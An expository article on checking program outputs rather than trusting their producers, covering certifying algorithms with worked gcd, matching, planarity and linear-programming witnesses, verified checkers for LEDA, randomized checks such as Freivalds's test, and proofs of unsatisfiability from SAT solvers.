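# Checking results instead of trusting their producers: certifying algorithms, proof kernels, the de Bruijn criterion and translation validation

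## What checking an answer establishes, and what it takes for granted

Result checking means testing each answer a program returns instead of relying on the program to be right. This is needed because outputs rarely show whether they are correct. A faulty compiler emits machine code that looks much like a correct compiler's, and a wrong number looks like any other number. Mehlhorn writes in the lecture slides *Certifying Algorithms* that the user "has no way to know".

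Ordinary testing narrows this gap but doesn't close it, because a tester can try only a few inputs. *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry* (Barendregt, 2007) gives the example of a device with a 17 × 17 array of switches, which has 2²⁸⁹ possible positions, more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe. Two methods are stronger. One is to prove once, before the program is used, that it returns a right answer on every input. The computer scientist John McCarthy argued for this in *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* (1985), notes for a talk he had last given in 1962, where he called debugging programs "a mathematical disgrace". The other is to check each answer the program produces, without examining the program itself.

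The *producer* is the program, person or AI system that generates an answer, and nobody needs to trust it. The *checker* is the program that accepts or rejects one particular answer. The *specification* states precisely what counts as a correct answer for a given input. Often the producer also outputs a *witness* (many authors call it a certificate), which is extra data that makes the answer easy to check. The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for an accepted answer to be right.

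Four families of methods check results instead of trusting the programs that produce them. Certifying algorithms return a witness with each answer. Some proof assistants, programs for writing formal mathematics, let only a small kernel create theorems. Others store a complete record of each proof, which an independent program can recheck. Translation validation compares a compiler's input with its output after every run.

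### A worked example

The greatest common divisor (gcd) of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both. Euclid's algorithm finds it by repeated division with remainder. For 1071 and 462 the steps are:

1071 = 2 × 462 + 147

462 = 3 × 147 + 21

147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The last nonzero remainder, 21, is the answer. The extended form of the algorithm also records each remainder as a combination of the two inputs. Since 147 = 1071 − 2 × 462, the second line gives 21 = 462 − 3 × 147 = −3 × 1071 + 7 × 462. The extended algorithm returns 21 with the coefficients −3 and 7, which serve as the witness.

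Now take a reader who sees only the three numbers 21, −3 and 7 and knows nothing of where they came from. Two pieces of arithmetic settle the matter:

- 21 divides both inputs, because 1071 = 51 × 21 and 462 = 22 × 21.
- −3 × 1071 + 7 × 462 = −3213 + 3234 = 21.

The division shows that 21 is a common divisor, and the sum shows that no larger one exists. Any number that divides both 1071 and 462 also divides −3 × 1071 and 7 × 462, so it divides their sum, 21, and cannot be larger than 21. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) prove the general lemma the same way in their survey *Certifying Algorithms*: if a nonnegative number g divides a and b, and g = xa + yb for some integers x and y, then g is the gcd of a and b.

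Both tests are necessary. The number 7 divides 1071 and 462, but no integer coefficients yield 7, because every sum of multiples of the two inputs is a multiple of 21. The number 42 equals −6 × 1071 + 14 × 462, but it does not divide 1071. A wrong positive answer fails at least one of the tests, whatever coefficients come with it.

This argument doesn't depend on Euclid's algorithm. The coefficients could have come from a guess or a program full of errors, and other coefficients would also work (19 and −44 also give 21). The reader doesn't need to know the theorem that suitable coefficients exist for every pair of numbers, though it matters to whoever designs the producer.

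### The general argument

Write x for the input, y for the answer and w for the witness, and let ψ(x, y) stand for the specification, "y is a correct answer for x". To prove a producer P correct is to establish:

for every x: ψ(x, P(x))

To rely on a checker C, one needs a different theorem:

for every x, y and w: if C accepts (x, y, w), then ψ(x, y)

A checker with this property is *sound*, meaning it never accepts a wrong answer. Both statements cover all inputs, but the second doesn't mention P. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy gives the corresponding pair of formulas for compilers. He then combines an unproved compiler with a checker that has been proved sound, and the combination reports an error whenever the checker rejects the compiler's output. This gives as strong a guarantee as proving the compiler itself correct.

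An accepted answer is correct, no matter what produced it, if the specification expresses what the user meant, the checker is sound, and the checker ran as written.

The last clause makes the method widely applicable, because the check works the same way whether an error comes from a programming slip, a hardware fault in the producer's machine or deliberate sabotage. McConnell and colleagues observe that if someone tampers with the producer and its output still passes, the user has received a correct result and has no reason to care about the tampering. The same clause explains the interest in checking the work of AI systems, whose inner workings nobody can inspect. However, a check establishes only that one answer is correct for one input, which *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) calls "formal instance correctness". A producer that has passed many checks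 may still give a wrong answer for the next input.

Each premise names something in the trusted base, and each can be false. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that returns 1, 2, 3 for every input satisfies it. As McConnell and colleagues point out, the specification must also require that the output contain the same elements as the input. No proof can fully establish that a specification captures the desired behaviour. Barendregt describes a square with the desired behaviour and the product on the side of reality, and the specification and the design on the side of mathematics. A proof connects the design to the specification. The links between desired behaviour and specification, and between design and product, remain matters of human judgement and engineering, whether the producer is proved correct or its answer is checked.

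Assuming that the checker ran as written means trusting the machine, the compiler and the data the checker reads. A gcd checker that uses fixed-size integers may overflow on large inputs and accept an equality that does not hold. If the producer can alter the input before the checker reads it, the checker can end up approving the answer to a different question, so McConnell and colleagues advise that the checker keep a private copy of the input or monitor all changes to it.

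The checker is itself a program, so its soundness is also open to question. Barendregt replies that the chain of checkers has to end in a tool simple enough for people to inspect. Checking an answer therefore still requires trusting a program, though a small one instead of a large and complicated one. It also requires trusting a specification, which a proof that the producer is correct would have needed anyway.

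### Both methods in one library

Recent work on the extended gcd shows how the two methods behave when something goes wrong. The Go programming language's standard library uses the algorithm to generate private keys for RSA, a widely used encryption scheme. The key requires a number that, when multiplied by the input a, leaves remainder 1 on division by n. This number, called a modular inverse, is one of the two coefficients the algorithm computes. Comments in the Go code cited, as justification for Go's version, a machine-checked proof about the version in BoringSSL, Google's cryptographic library.

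Arquint (2026), in *GCD*, tried to carry that proof over to the Go code and failed, because the theorem, though true, was about a different program. The Go code updated the coefficients by a different rule and accepted a wider range of inputs, and each difference broke conditions the proof depended on. The programmer and three reviewers had missed both differences.

When Arquint reported the deviations in March 2026, nobody had a proof for the Go code as it stood. Arquint and one of the code's owners didn't know whether the algorithm ever went wrong, but they agreed that the deviations caused "at most an availability issue" for key generation. The surrounding code tests the inverse before using it, so a wrong value would have led to an error message and no key.

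Arquint later proved that the existing code still returned correct results, because the faulty coefficients never influenced the output. The work, which also covered a corrected version, took about two person-weeks with the help of an AI coding agent and needed 978 lines of specification and proof for 162 lines of code. Unlike a test of a single run, the proof gives assurance before the first run that the program always halts and returns correct results for every permitted input. The proof has its own trusted base, which Arquint lists as the verification tool and the automatic solver behind it, 14 short functions whose behaviour the proof assumes, and the treatment of machine integers as if they had no upper limit.

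Other producers have taken far more work to prove correct. In *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms*, Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow (2019) recall an attempt to prove a 330-line program for matching, the problem of choosing as many links of a network as possible so that no two share an endpoint. The researchers gave up after estimating that the proof would take several man-years, though they had proved a checker for the same problem. A decade later, Abdulaziz took up the underlying algorithm and had largely finished its proof by 2019.

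### Soundness, completeness and refused answers

A checker is *complete* if it accepts every right answer that comes with a proper witness. An incomplete checker can reject a right answer, but the user then knows they have no answer to act on. If the checker is unsound, it can accept a wrong answer and give the user more reason to believe it. Only soundness matters for safety, if safety means never acting on a wrong answer.

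A checker can easily be unsound because it omits a test that seemed too obvious to write down. The gcd lemma requires g to be nonnegative. A checker that omits this condition accepts −21 with the coefficients 3 and −7, since −21 divides both inputs and 3 × 1071 − 7 × 462 = −21. LEDA, a library of algorithms that Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher began in 1989, had a similar bug. Its checker for matchings never tested whether the chosen links belonged to the network. Abdulaziz and colleagues report that researchers discovered the omission only when they tried to prove the checker correct. Mehlhorn calls that checker "incomplete" in the everyday sense that it lacked a test, but it was unsound by the definitions above.

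Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that refuses everything is sound. Leroy notes that a compiler reporting an error on every program likewise meets the formal definition of a verified compiler, "although useless". Arquint's specification of the Go function similarly guarantees properties of the result only when the function returns no error. Soundness does not establish whether a system delivers answers often enough, which developers usually determine by testing and experience.

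Checking thus guarantees that an accepted answer is correct, but not that the user will get one. The checker may even reject a correct answer. If a producer returns 21 with the coefficients −3 and 8, the sum comes to 483 and the checker refuses, although 21 is right. For some tasks, every sound checker must reject some correct answers. Leroy notes that no algorithm can decide in general whether compiled code preserves the meaning of its source program, so a checker for compilers has to turn away some correct translations. The lecture slides in Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers* describe a system that stops whenever the check fails, and say "we must hope it seldom fail-stops!" How much that matters depends on the use. Someone generating an encryption key can try again, but a flight controller may be in danger simply because it receives no answer in time.

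### When checking is cheaper than finding

Checking saves the most work where the producer has to search and the witness records what the search found. A solved sudoku takes a minute to verify, however long it took to solve. Some mathematical proofs also take far less time to check than to find. Mathematicians had tried for decades to prove that Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions to the expected behaviour of certain functions in number theory, do not exist. An internal OpenAI model proved this in October 2026. The original proof ran to eight pages and the Oxford mathematician Ben Green soon cut it to five, a length an expert can check in a few hours, according to 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026).

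Nobody has proved that such a gap must exist. The P versus NP question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly verify. *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 2026) still listed the question as unsolved in late November 2026. That month, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP. Researchers had considered the analogue a "warmup" for the main problem since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

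Checking a gcd is only modestly faster than computing it. According to GMP's *Extended GCD*, a manual page for a library that computes with very large numbers, finding the gcd takes time of order M(N) log N, with or without the coefficients, where M(N) is the time to multiply two N-digit numbers. Checking takes a fixed number of multiplications and divisions, hence time of order M(N), so the saving grows only with the logarithm of N. For 1071 and 462 there is no saving, because Euclid's algorithm needs three divisions, while the checker needs two divisions, two multiplications and an addition. The checker's advantage here is its simplicity, since it has no loop and can be proved correct in a few lines.

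Without a witness, checking an answer can lose even a large speed advantage over computing it. McConnell and colleagues explain why for questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as yes or no. If a checker could judge a bare "yes" or "no" much faster than any program can work out the answer, one could submit both and see which one the checker accepts. Doing so would itself be a fast way to work out the answer.

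Checking can also be slow when errors must be caught immediately. A priority queue, for example, is a data structure that stores items and returns the smallest on request. McConnell and colleagues prove that any checker that catches each of the queue's errors immediately must, in the worst case, spend time per operation that grows with the logarithm of the number of items, which is as much time as running the queue itself takes. If the user can accept delayed error reports, checking adds only a constant amount of time per operation on average.

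## Certifying algorithms: answers that come with a witness

A certifying algorithm returns a witness with every answer. The extended Euclidean algorithm, for example, returns two coefficients as its witness. Such algorithms are centuries old, though the name dates only from 2003, according to Mehlhorn's slides. By 2010 McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100, which covered the problems usually taught in an introductory algorithms course.

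Most of the examples below concern graphs. A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges, each of which joins two vertices.

### The definitions

Many programs are required to give a correct answer only for suitable inputs, so McConnell and colleagues split the specification in two. The *precondition* φ(x) defines which inputs the program has to handle, and the *postcondition* ψ(x, y) defines which outputs y are correct for x. The checker tests whether a *witness predicate* W(x, y, w) holds for the input, output and witness together. For the gcd, this predicate consists of the division test and the sum.

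The definitions differ in what the witness establishes when the input may be unsuitable:

- A *strongly certifying* algorithm halts on every input. Its witness proves either that the input violates the precondition or that the output satisfies the postcondition, and it shows which of the two is the case.
- A *certifying* algorithm also halts on every input, but its witness may prove only that φ(x) is false or ψ(x, y) is true, without settling which.
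- A *weakly certifying* algorithm gives the same guarantee as a certifying one whenever it halts. On inputs that violate the precondition it may run forever.

If every input is allowed, the three definitions coincide.

Binary search is certifying but not strongly certifying. It looks for a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the stretch where the number could be. If the number is missing, the witness is a pair of neighbouring entries, one smaller than the number and one larger. If it searches for 3 in the unsorted list 1, 5, 3, 7, it compares 3 with 5, then with 1, and answers "no", with the neighbours 1 and 5 as witness. The checker accepts this wrong answer, which the definition of a certifying algorithm allows because the list violates the precondition. Testing whether the list is sorted would mean reading all of it, which takes far longer than the search. With an algorithm of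 this kind, the user has to trust that the input meets the precondition, and that assumption becomes part of the trusted base.

A program that tries random truth values until a logical formula comes out true is weakly certifying. The values it finds are an excellent witness, but if no values work, the program never stops. McConnell and colleagues note that one can make such an algorithm strongly certifying if a certifying algorithm exists for testing the precondition. One runs that test first and starts the weakly certifying algorithm only on inputs that pass.

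### What makes a good witness

McConnell and colleagues set two requirements for a witness predicate:

- *Simplicity:* there is an easy proof that the predicate implies a correct answer.
- *Checkability:* it is trivial to determine whether the predicate holds. They suggest several ways to make this precise, for example that the checker runs in time proportional to the combined length of input, output and witness, or that someone can formally verify the checker.

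They don't define "easy" and "trivial" mathematically, and they concede that whether an algorithm counts as certifying is "a matter of taste". The requirements still exclude two useless kinds of witness. One is a complete log of the program's run. A checker can replay the log, but proving that it implies a correct answer amounts to proving the program correct. The other results from using the postcondition itself as the witness predicate. The proof is then immediate, but the checker has to solve the original problem.

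As with the gcd, only the designer of the producer needs to know that a witness always exists, and the proof is often deep.

Shortest paths show why the simplicity requirement matters. Suppose a program reports, for every vertex v of a network of one-way roads, the length D(v) of the shortest route from a starting point s. If all road lengths are positive, three tests prove that the distances are right. The first is that D(s) is 0. The second is that no road from u to v offers a shortcut, so D(v) is at most D(u) plus the road's length. The third is that every vertex v other than s has an incoming road from some vertex u for which D(v) equals D(u) plus the road's length. Wrong distances can pass these tests if some roads have length 0. For example, suppose a road of length 1 runs from s to u, and roads of length 0 run from u to v and from v back to u. Setting all three distances to 0 passes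 every test, because the road from u satisfies the third test for v and the road from v satisfies it for u, yet the true distance to both is 1. McConnell and colleagues repair the witness by adding a number for each vertex, which must increase along every zero-length road used to satisfy the third test.

The extra time needed to produce and check a witness depends on the problem. For two-colouring, matching and network flows, the best known algorithms already produce a witness, and checking it takes almost no time by comparison. For testing whether a graph is planar, certification multiplies the running time by a factor between 2 and 10. For testing whether a graph stays connected after the removal of any two vertices, fast algorithms take time proportional to the size of the graph, but the best certifying algorithm known in 2010 took quadratic time.

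### Two colours or an odd cycle

A graph is two-colourable, or bipartite, if one can colour each vertex red or blue so that every edge joins a red vertex to a blue one. A conventional program that tests for this property answers yes or no. A certifying program returns a colouring if the answer is yes and an odd cycle (a closed path with an odd number of edges) if the answer is no.

A graph with an odd cycle cannot be two-coloured because the colours must alternate along the cycle. Going once around takes an odd number of steps, so the starting vertex would need both colours.

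For example, five vertices a, b, c, d and e might be joined in that order in a ring. The program colours a red, then its neighbours b and e blue, then their remaining neighbours c and d red. For each vertex, it records which neighbour determined the colour. It then checks the edges and finds that the adjacent vertices c and d are both red. Following the recorded neighbours back from c and d gives the paths c–b–a and d–e–a, which together with the edge c–d form an odd cycle of length five.

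This works for any graph. Two vertices of the same colour are either both an even number of steps from the start or both an odd number, so their paths to the start have an even total length, and the edge between the vertices makes the total odd. If the paths merge before they reach the start, the program drops the shared part from both, which removes an even number of edges.

The checker is simple in both cases. For a colouring, it checks each edge once. For a cycle, it confirms that the edges belong to the graph, form a closed path and are odd in number.

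### A maximum matching

Two-colouring is easy even without a witness. Finding a maximum matching, a largest set of edges no two of which share a vertex, is much harder. In the ring of five, the edges a–b and c–d form a matching of size 2 and leave e unmatched. No larger matching exists, since three edges would need six vertices. In a large graph with many unmatched vertices, it is usually far from obvious that no larger matching exists.

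Jack Edmonds found a suitable witness in 1965. An *odd-set cover* labels every vertex with a nonnegative whole number so that each edge either touches a vertex labelled 1 or joins two vertices with the same label, which must be 2 or more. Let nᵢ be the number of vertices with label i. Then every matching N satisfies

|N| ≤ n₁ + ⌊n₂/2⌋ + ⌊n₃/2⌋ + …

where |N| is the number of edges in N and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The proof takes two steps. The edges of N that touch a vertex labelled 1 number at most n₁, because no two of them share a vertex. Every other edge of N joins two vertices with the same label i ≥ 2 and uses up both, so there are at most ⌊nᵢ/2⌋ such edges for each i.

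If a matching is as large as this bound, no larger one exists. In the ring of five, every vertex can have the label 2. Every edge then joins two vertices with the same label, n₂ is 5, and the bound is ⌊5/2⌋ = 2. The matching a–b, c–d has two edges, so it is a maximum.

The rounding is essential. With only the labels 0 and 1, three vertices of the ring would need the label 1 so that every edge touches one of them, and the bound would be 3. The choice of labels also affects the bound. Two separate triangles have a maximum matching of size 2. Labelling one triangle 2 and the other 3 gives the bound 1 + 1 = 2, but labelling all six vertices 2 gives 3.

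Edmonds also proved that every maximum matching has an odd-set cover that reaches the bound. This is the difficult part, and the checker doesn't depend on it. In LEDA, the checker is 26 lines long, about a tenth the length of the program that finds the matching.

### Duality as a source of witnesses

Linear programming supplies witnesses for a whole class of problems. The task is to make a weighted sum of variables as large as possible while other weighted sums stay within given limits. For example, let x₁ and x₂ be nonnegative, and maximise x₁ + x₂ subject to

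2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4

x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 5

A solver returns x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, with the value 3. Adding the two constraints and dividing by 3 gives x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3, which shows that no better solution exists. The multipliers, 1/3 for each constraint, are the witness, and checking them requires only basic arithmetic.

In general, the problem is to maximise cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0, where A is a matrix and b, c and x are vectors. The witness is a vector y ≥ 0 of multipliers with yᵀA ≥ cᵀ. Finding the multipliers that give the lowest bound yᵀb is itself a linear programming problem, the *dual* of the original. For all permitted x and y,

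cᵀx ≤ yᵀAx ≤ yᵀb

The first inequality holds because yᵀA ≥ cᵀ and x ≥ 0, and the second because Ax ≤ b and y ≥ 0. If cᵀx = yᵀb, then x is optimal. Proving that a matching y exists whenever both problems have permitted solutions is harder.

Many witnesses are special cases of duality. To show that a flow through a network is as large as possible, an algorithm can provide a cut that separates the source from the destination and has a total capacity equal to the flow. McConnell and colleagues report that LEDA's checkers for network and matching problems rely mostly on duality.

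Practical solvers compute with rounded numbers, so their x and y satisfy the equation only approximately. But they also return a *basis*, which records the constraints and variables that determine the solution. A checker can use the basis to recompute x and y as exact fractions, then test whether both satisfy their constraints. Without checks, solvers can return wrong answers undetected. For example, version 4.2 of the commercial package Mathematica returned 2 when asked for the smallest x with x = 1 and x = 2. Substituting 2 into the first constraint would have exposed the error.

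### How a faulty planarity test changed LEDA

A graph is planar if one can draw it without edges crossing. In 1991 the LEDA library gained a planarity test based on a well-known algorithm by John Hopcroft and Robert Tarjan, and its developers, Mehlhorn and Näher, tried it on a small number of graphs. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) recounts that in 1993 a researcher sent them a planar drawing of a graph that LEDA had declared non-planar. The two developers needed several days to find the bug.

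The algorithm was correct, and its reputation was one reason users had accepted the program's answers. For planar graphs, the program already returned an embedding that users could inspect. The error was in its answers that a graph was not planar, which it gave without justification. Mehlhorn and Näher concluded that a program should justify its answers in a way its users can easily check.

The justification for non-planar graphs is a theorem that Kazimierz Kuratowski proved in 1930. A graph is non-planar exactly when it contains one of two patterns, K₅ or K₃,₃, possibly with extra vertices along the edges. K₅ has five vertices and all ten edges between them. K₃,₃ has two groups of three vertices and all nine edges from one group to the other. The user needs to know only that these two patterns are non-planar. This follows from Euler's formula, n + f = m + 2, which holds for every planar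 drawing of a connected graph with n vertices, m edges and f regions, counting the outer one. By this formula, K₅ would need 7 regions. Each region has at least three edges on its border and each edge borders at most two regions, so ten edges allow at most 6 regions. K₃,₃ would need 5 regions, each with at least four edges on its border, and nine edges allow at most 4.

Mehlhorn and Näher found the known fast methods for locating a Kuratowski pattern in a non-planar graph too complicated to implement. They began with a simple method that goes through the edges one by one and deletes each one if the graph stays non-planar without it. The remaining edges form the pattern. This took quadratic time, and they later developed a linear-time method.

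To show that a graph is planar, LEDA returns a *combinatorial embedding*, which lists the edges around each vertex in counterclockwise order. It doesn't use a drawing, since it is hard to check quickly that no two edges of a drawing cross. The checker walks along an edge from u to v, leaves v by the edge after that one in v's list, and continues this way until it is about to repeat its first step. Each walk traces the border of one region. When the checker has covered every edge in both directions, it counts the walks as f and tests Euler's formula, n + f = m + 2, where n is the number of vertices and m the number of edges. For a connected graph, the formula holds exactly if the embedding is planar. For example, a triangle with an extra edge hanging from each of two corners has five vertices, five edges and two walks, so both sides equal 7.

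Around 1995 Mehlhorn and Näher adopted the principle for the whole LEDA library and reimplemented its algorithms. Mehlhorn describes LEDA as the first large library designed this way. The work also exposed gaps in the specifications. While designing a checker, for example, the developers noticed that one of their programs relied on the unstated assumption that every vertex had at least one edge. Some parts, such as the algorithms for LEDA's number types, still did not produce witnesses.

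Abdulaziz and colleagues report that by 2010 nobody had found an error in LEDA's graph algorithms for several years, despite heavy use in industry and research. This is encouraging but not conclusive evidence for certification, because the developers had also rewritten the programs when they introduced it. The checkers could also have missed errors, and at least one was faulty.

### Can every program be made certifying?

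A theorem by McConnell and colleagues appears to settle this question. Every deterministic program without a precondition has a strongly certifying counterpart that takes at most a constant factor longer, provided a formal proof of the program's correctness is available.

The counterpart runs the original program and outputs a witness containing the program's text, the proof that the program is correct, and a log of the run. The checker verifies the proof with a proof-checking program and replays the log with an interpreter to confirm that this text produced y on input x. If both checks succeed, y is correct, because the program is correct on every input. The proof is the same for every x, so checking it adds only a fixed amount of time.

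With a precondition, the same construction yields a weakly certifying program. A stronger result is impossible in general. One counterexample is the task of running a given program s on given data x, with the precondition that s halts on x. An ordinary interpreter does this, but a certifying algorithm H would have to halt on every pair (s, x) and still return the right result whenever s halts on x. One could then write a program P that takes a program text s, computes H(s, s) and returns something different. P always halts because H does. If p is the text of P, then H(p, p) must equal the result of P on p. But P on p returns something different from H(p, p), so H cannot exist.

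The positive theorem is weaker than it sounds because it assumes a formal proof that the producer is correct. Certifying algorithms are useful mainly because such proofs are often too hard to obtain, and anyone who has one doesn't need a witness to rule out programming errors. The checker also has to follow the entire computation, so checking saves no time. McConnell and colleagues concede that the construction is impractical, but they take "strong moral support" from it because it assures designers that there is a witness to find. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a short or natural witness, which is what designers want.

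Mehlhorn and his co-authors had set out to prove the opposite, that some programs can't be made certifying without becoming slower. In 2014 Mehlhorn still believed that "the opposite should be true", but he could prove the theorem for every formal definition he had tried. Several colleagues suggested a stricter definition, in which the witness's length and the checking time must be polynomial in the input's length. For yes-or-no questions, this would limit certification to problems where both answers have short witnesses. McConnell and colleagues rejected this because certification has also worked for harder optimisation problems, but they agreed that their definition should be reconsidered.

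### Proving LEDA's checkers correct

Until 2011, when people asked Mehlhorn how they could be sure the checkers were correct, he answered, "Because they are so simple." He and Harald Ganzinger had tried to prove some of them correct around 2000, but failed. Eyad Alkassar, Sascha Böhme, Lars Noschinski, Christine Rizkallah and Mehlhorn succeeded between 2011 and 2014.

Alkassar and colleagues divide the proof for the matching checker into three statements:

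- The program accepts exactly if the list of edges is a matching, the labels form an odd-set cover and the matching reaches the bound.
- Under these conditions, no larger matching exists. This is Edmonds's bound.
- The lists and arrays in the computer's memory correctly represent the graph, the matching and the labels that the theorem is about.

*A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* describes how the team used VCC, an automatic verifier for C programs, for the code and Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant with a small kernel, for the mathematics. The programmer adds conditions to the program as comments, and VCC turns them into logical formulas and passes these to an automatic solver. The team proved Edmonds's bound in Isabelle and then entered it into VCC as an axiom. Their trusted base therefore included both tools, the solver and the translation of statements between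 the tools.

*A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* verifies checkers for connectivity, shortest paths with nonnegative lengths, and maximum matchings. For each checker, it proves that the checker halts on every well-formed input, that it accepts if and only if the witness predicate holds, and that the predicate implies a correct answer. It does not prove that the LEDA library's algorithms always supply a valid witness.

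The matching checker adds up the terms n₁, ⌊n₂/2⌋ and so on. Proving that the sum never exceeds the largest number the machine can store was harder than proving that the checker computes it correctly. The team had to add bookkeeping to the program, used only in the proof, to show that every partial sum is at most the number of vertices.

LEDA's own matching checker didn't test whether the chosen edges belong to the graph or, as Alkassar and colleagues point out, whether they form a matching. Both tests are missing from the code that Abdulaziz and colleagues reprint. That code checks the labels thoroughly but uses only the length of the list of edges. For the ring of five with every vertex labelled 2, it would accept any list of two edges, including a–b and b–c, which share a vertex.

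LEDA is written in C++, which VCC couldn't handle, so the team translated the checkers by hand and used a simpler representation of graphs. The proofs therefore cover the translated checkers, not the code that LEDA's users run. They show that the checking algorithms are sound and that careful programmers can implement them correctly.

In *Verification of Certifying Computations through AutoCorres and Simpl*, Noschinski, Rizkallah and Mehlhorn called the earlier reliance on two tools a drawback and carried out the whole proof in Isabelle alone. They wrote some checkers in Simpl, a small programming language defined inside Isabelle, and others in C, which they translated into Isabelle with software from the project that verified the seL4 operating-system kernel. They verified checkers for connectivity and for non-planarity, and the latter required Noschinski to formalise basic graph theory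 first.

Rizkallah, in *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification*, did the same for shortest paths. The checker and its verification together take about 450 lines and build on earlier proofs about graphs and shortest paths. Rizkallah judges the single-tool method more trustworthy than the earlier one, for about as much effort. Learning it took time, and Rizkallah spent several months at NICTA, the Australian research centre that developed AutoCorres, the tool for reasoning about C. Trusting the proof now requires trusting only Isabelle's kernel, as Mehlhorn concludes, but anyone who runs the checker also relies on Isabelle's model of how C programs behave, the compiler and the machine.

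### Checks that need no witness

Some answers can be checked quickly without any additional data if the checker may make random choices. An old method for checking multiplication, described by al-Khwarizmi, also needs no additional data, but it makes no random choices. It adds up the digits of each number and repeats this on the result until one digit is left. For 17 × 23 = 391, the factors become 8 and 5, their product 40 becomes 4, and 391 also becomes 4. The method works because a number and its digit sum leave the same remainder when divided by 9. It misses every error that is a multiple of 9, so it would also accept 319.

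Choosing the divisor at random solves this problem. A wrong product differs from the right one by a number with a limited number of prime factors, and a randomly chosen prime is unlikely to be one of them. According to a bound that McConnell and colleagues prove, if the numbers have at most 1,024 binary digits and the checker picks a random prime below 2⁵³, it misses an error with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, less than one in a million.

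In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds described a similar test for a producer's claim that AB = C, where A, B and C are n × n matrices. In the simplest version, all entries are 0 or 1 and the arithmetic is modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0. The checker picks a random vector r of zeros and ones, computes Br, then A(Br) and Cr, and accepts if the last two agree. This takes three matrix-vector multiplications, or about 3n² multiplications of entries, whereas the schoolbook method of computing AB takes n³.

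If C is correct, the results always agree. If C is wrong, some row of AB − C has a 1, say in position j. Whatever the other entries of r are, one of the two possible values of its jth entry makes the row's product with r equal to 1, and then the results differ. The checker therefore catches the error with probability at least 1/2.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and let B have the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). The correct product has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 1). Suppose the producer instead returns a matrix C of all ones. For r = (1, 0), the checker gets A(Br) = (0, 1) but Cr = (1, 1), so it rejects C. For r = (0, 1), both results are (1, 1), so the checker misses the error. Of the four possible vectors, the two that begin with 1 reveal the error.

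Repeating the test with new random vectors quickly reduces the risk of accepting a wrong product. After 20 independent trials, that risk is at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. For n = 1,000, the 20 trials take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the schoolbook method.

This is a weaker guarantee than soundness, because Freivalds's checker accepts any given wrong answer with a small probability. That probability is over the checker's random choices, and it is not the chance that an accepted answer is wrong. If a producer is always wrong, every answer it gets past the checker is wrong, even if few do get past. Out of a million wrong products, at most about one would be expected to pass.

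The trusted base also includes the source of randomness. A producer that could predict the vectors could tailor a wrong matrix to them, just as the matrix of ones in the example passes whenever r is (0, 1). A record of someone else's successful trials is therefore weak evidence unless one trusts how that person chose the vectors, whereas anyone can check a witness such as an odd cycle without trusting how it was produced.

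For some producers, a randomized check may be the best one available. A Monte Carlo algorithm finishes within a fixed time but sometimes returns a wrong answer. McConnell and colleagues point out that with an equally fast deterministic checker, one could rerun the algorithm until the checker accepted its answer. The combination would never be wrong and would take about as long on average. So if a problem has no known algorithm that is both this fast and always correct, it has no known checker of this kind.

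Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a general theory of checking without witnesses, which they first published in 1989. In their scheme, the checker tests a program's answer on one input by running the same program on other inputs. The checker accepts with high probability if the program is correct on all inputs, and rejects with high probability if the answer being checked is wrong. If that answer is right but the program is wrong on some other input, the checker may accept or reject.

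One of their examples is graph isomorphism, the question of whether two graphs G and H are the same apart from their vertex names. Suppose the program answers that they differ. The checker picks one of the two at random, shuffles its vertex names and, without revealing the choice, runs the program to test whether the result is the same as G. If G and H really differ, a correct program answers yes exactly when the checker picked G. If they are the same, the shuffled graph gives no clue to the choice, so the program's answer fits it only half the time. Twenty rounds again reduce the risk of accepting a wrong answer to less than one in a million.

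This approach works with existing programs, whereas a certifying algorithm often requires a new program. McConnell and colleagues object that Blum and Kannan assume the checker is correct, yet allow it to be any polynomial-time program, however complicated.

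## Proofs of impossibility from SAT and optimisation solvers

A SAT solver looks for truth values that make a logical formula true. Engineers use SAT solvers to check hardware and software, and mathematicians use them for problems with finitely many cases. The formula is a list of *clauses*, each made of *literals* (variables or their negations) joined by "or". The formula is *satisfiable* if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

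The solver's two possible answers need different witnesses. A satisfying assignment is its own witness, because a checker only has to find a true literal in each clause. An "unsatisfiable" answer comes with no assignment to check, and a formula with n variables has 2ⁿ assignments, too many to try when n is large. PB Competition's *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026), the results page of a contest for a related kind of solver, warns that an "unsatisfiable" answer given without a proof "is not reliable". The organisers run every reported solution through a verifier, but they test a report of unsatisfiability only by checking whether another solver found a solution.

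Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2026) note in *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* that the worst-case length of a proof of unsatisfiability is exponential unless NP = coNP. That equality would mean that every problem with short witnesses for "yes" answers also has short witnesses for "no" answers.

### Refuting four clauses

Write ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or". Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, illustrates such a proof with four clauses:

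1. x ∨ y
2. x ∨ ¬y
3. ¬x ∨ y
4. ¬x ∨ ¬y

The solver first adds a fifth clause, x. The checker confirms that it follows from the other four by assuming ¬x and looking for a contradiction. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes both literals of clause 2 false. This contradiction shows that x is true in every assignment that satisfies the four clauses.

The solver then adds the empty clause, which has no literals and can never be true. This time the checker needs no assumption. Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 then forces y, and clause 4 becomes false, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

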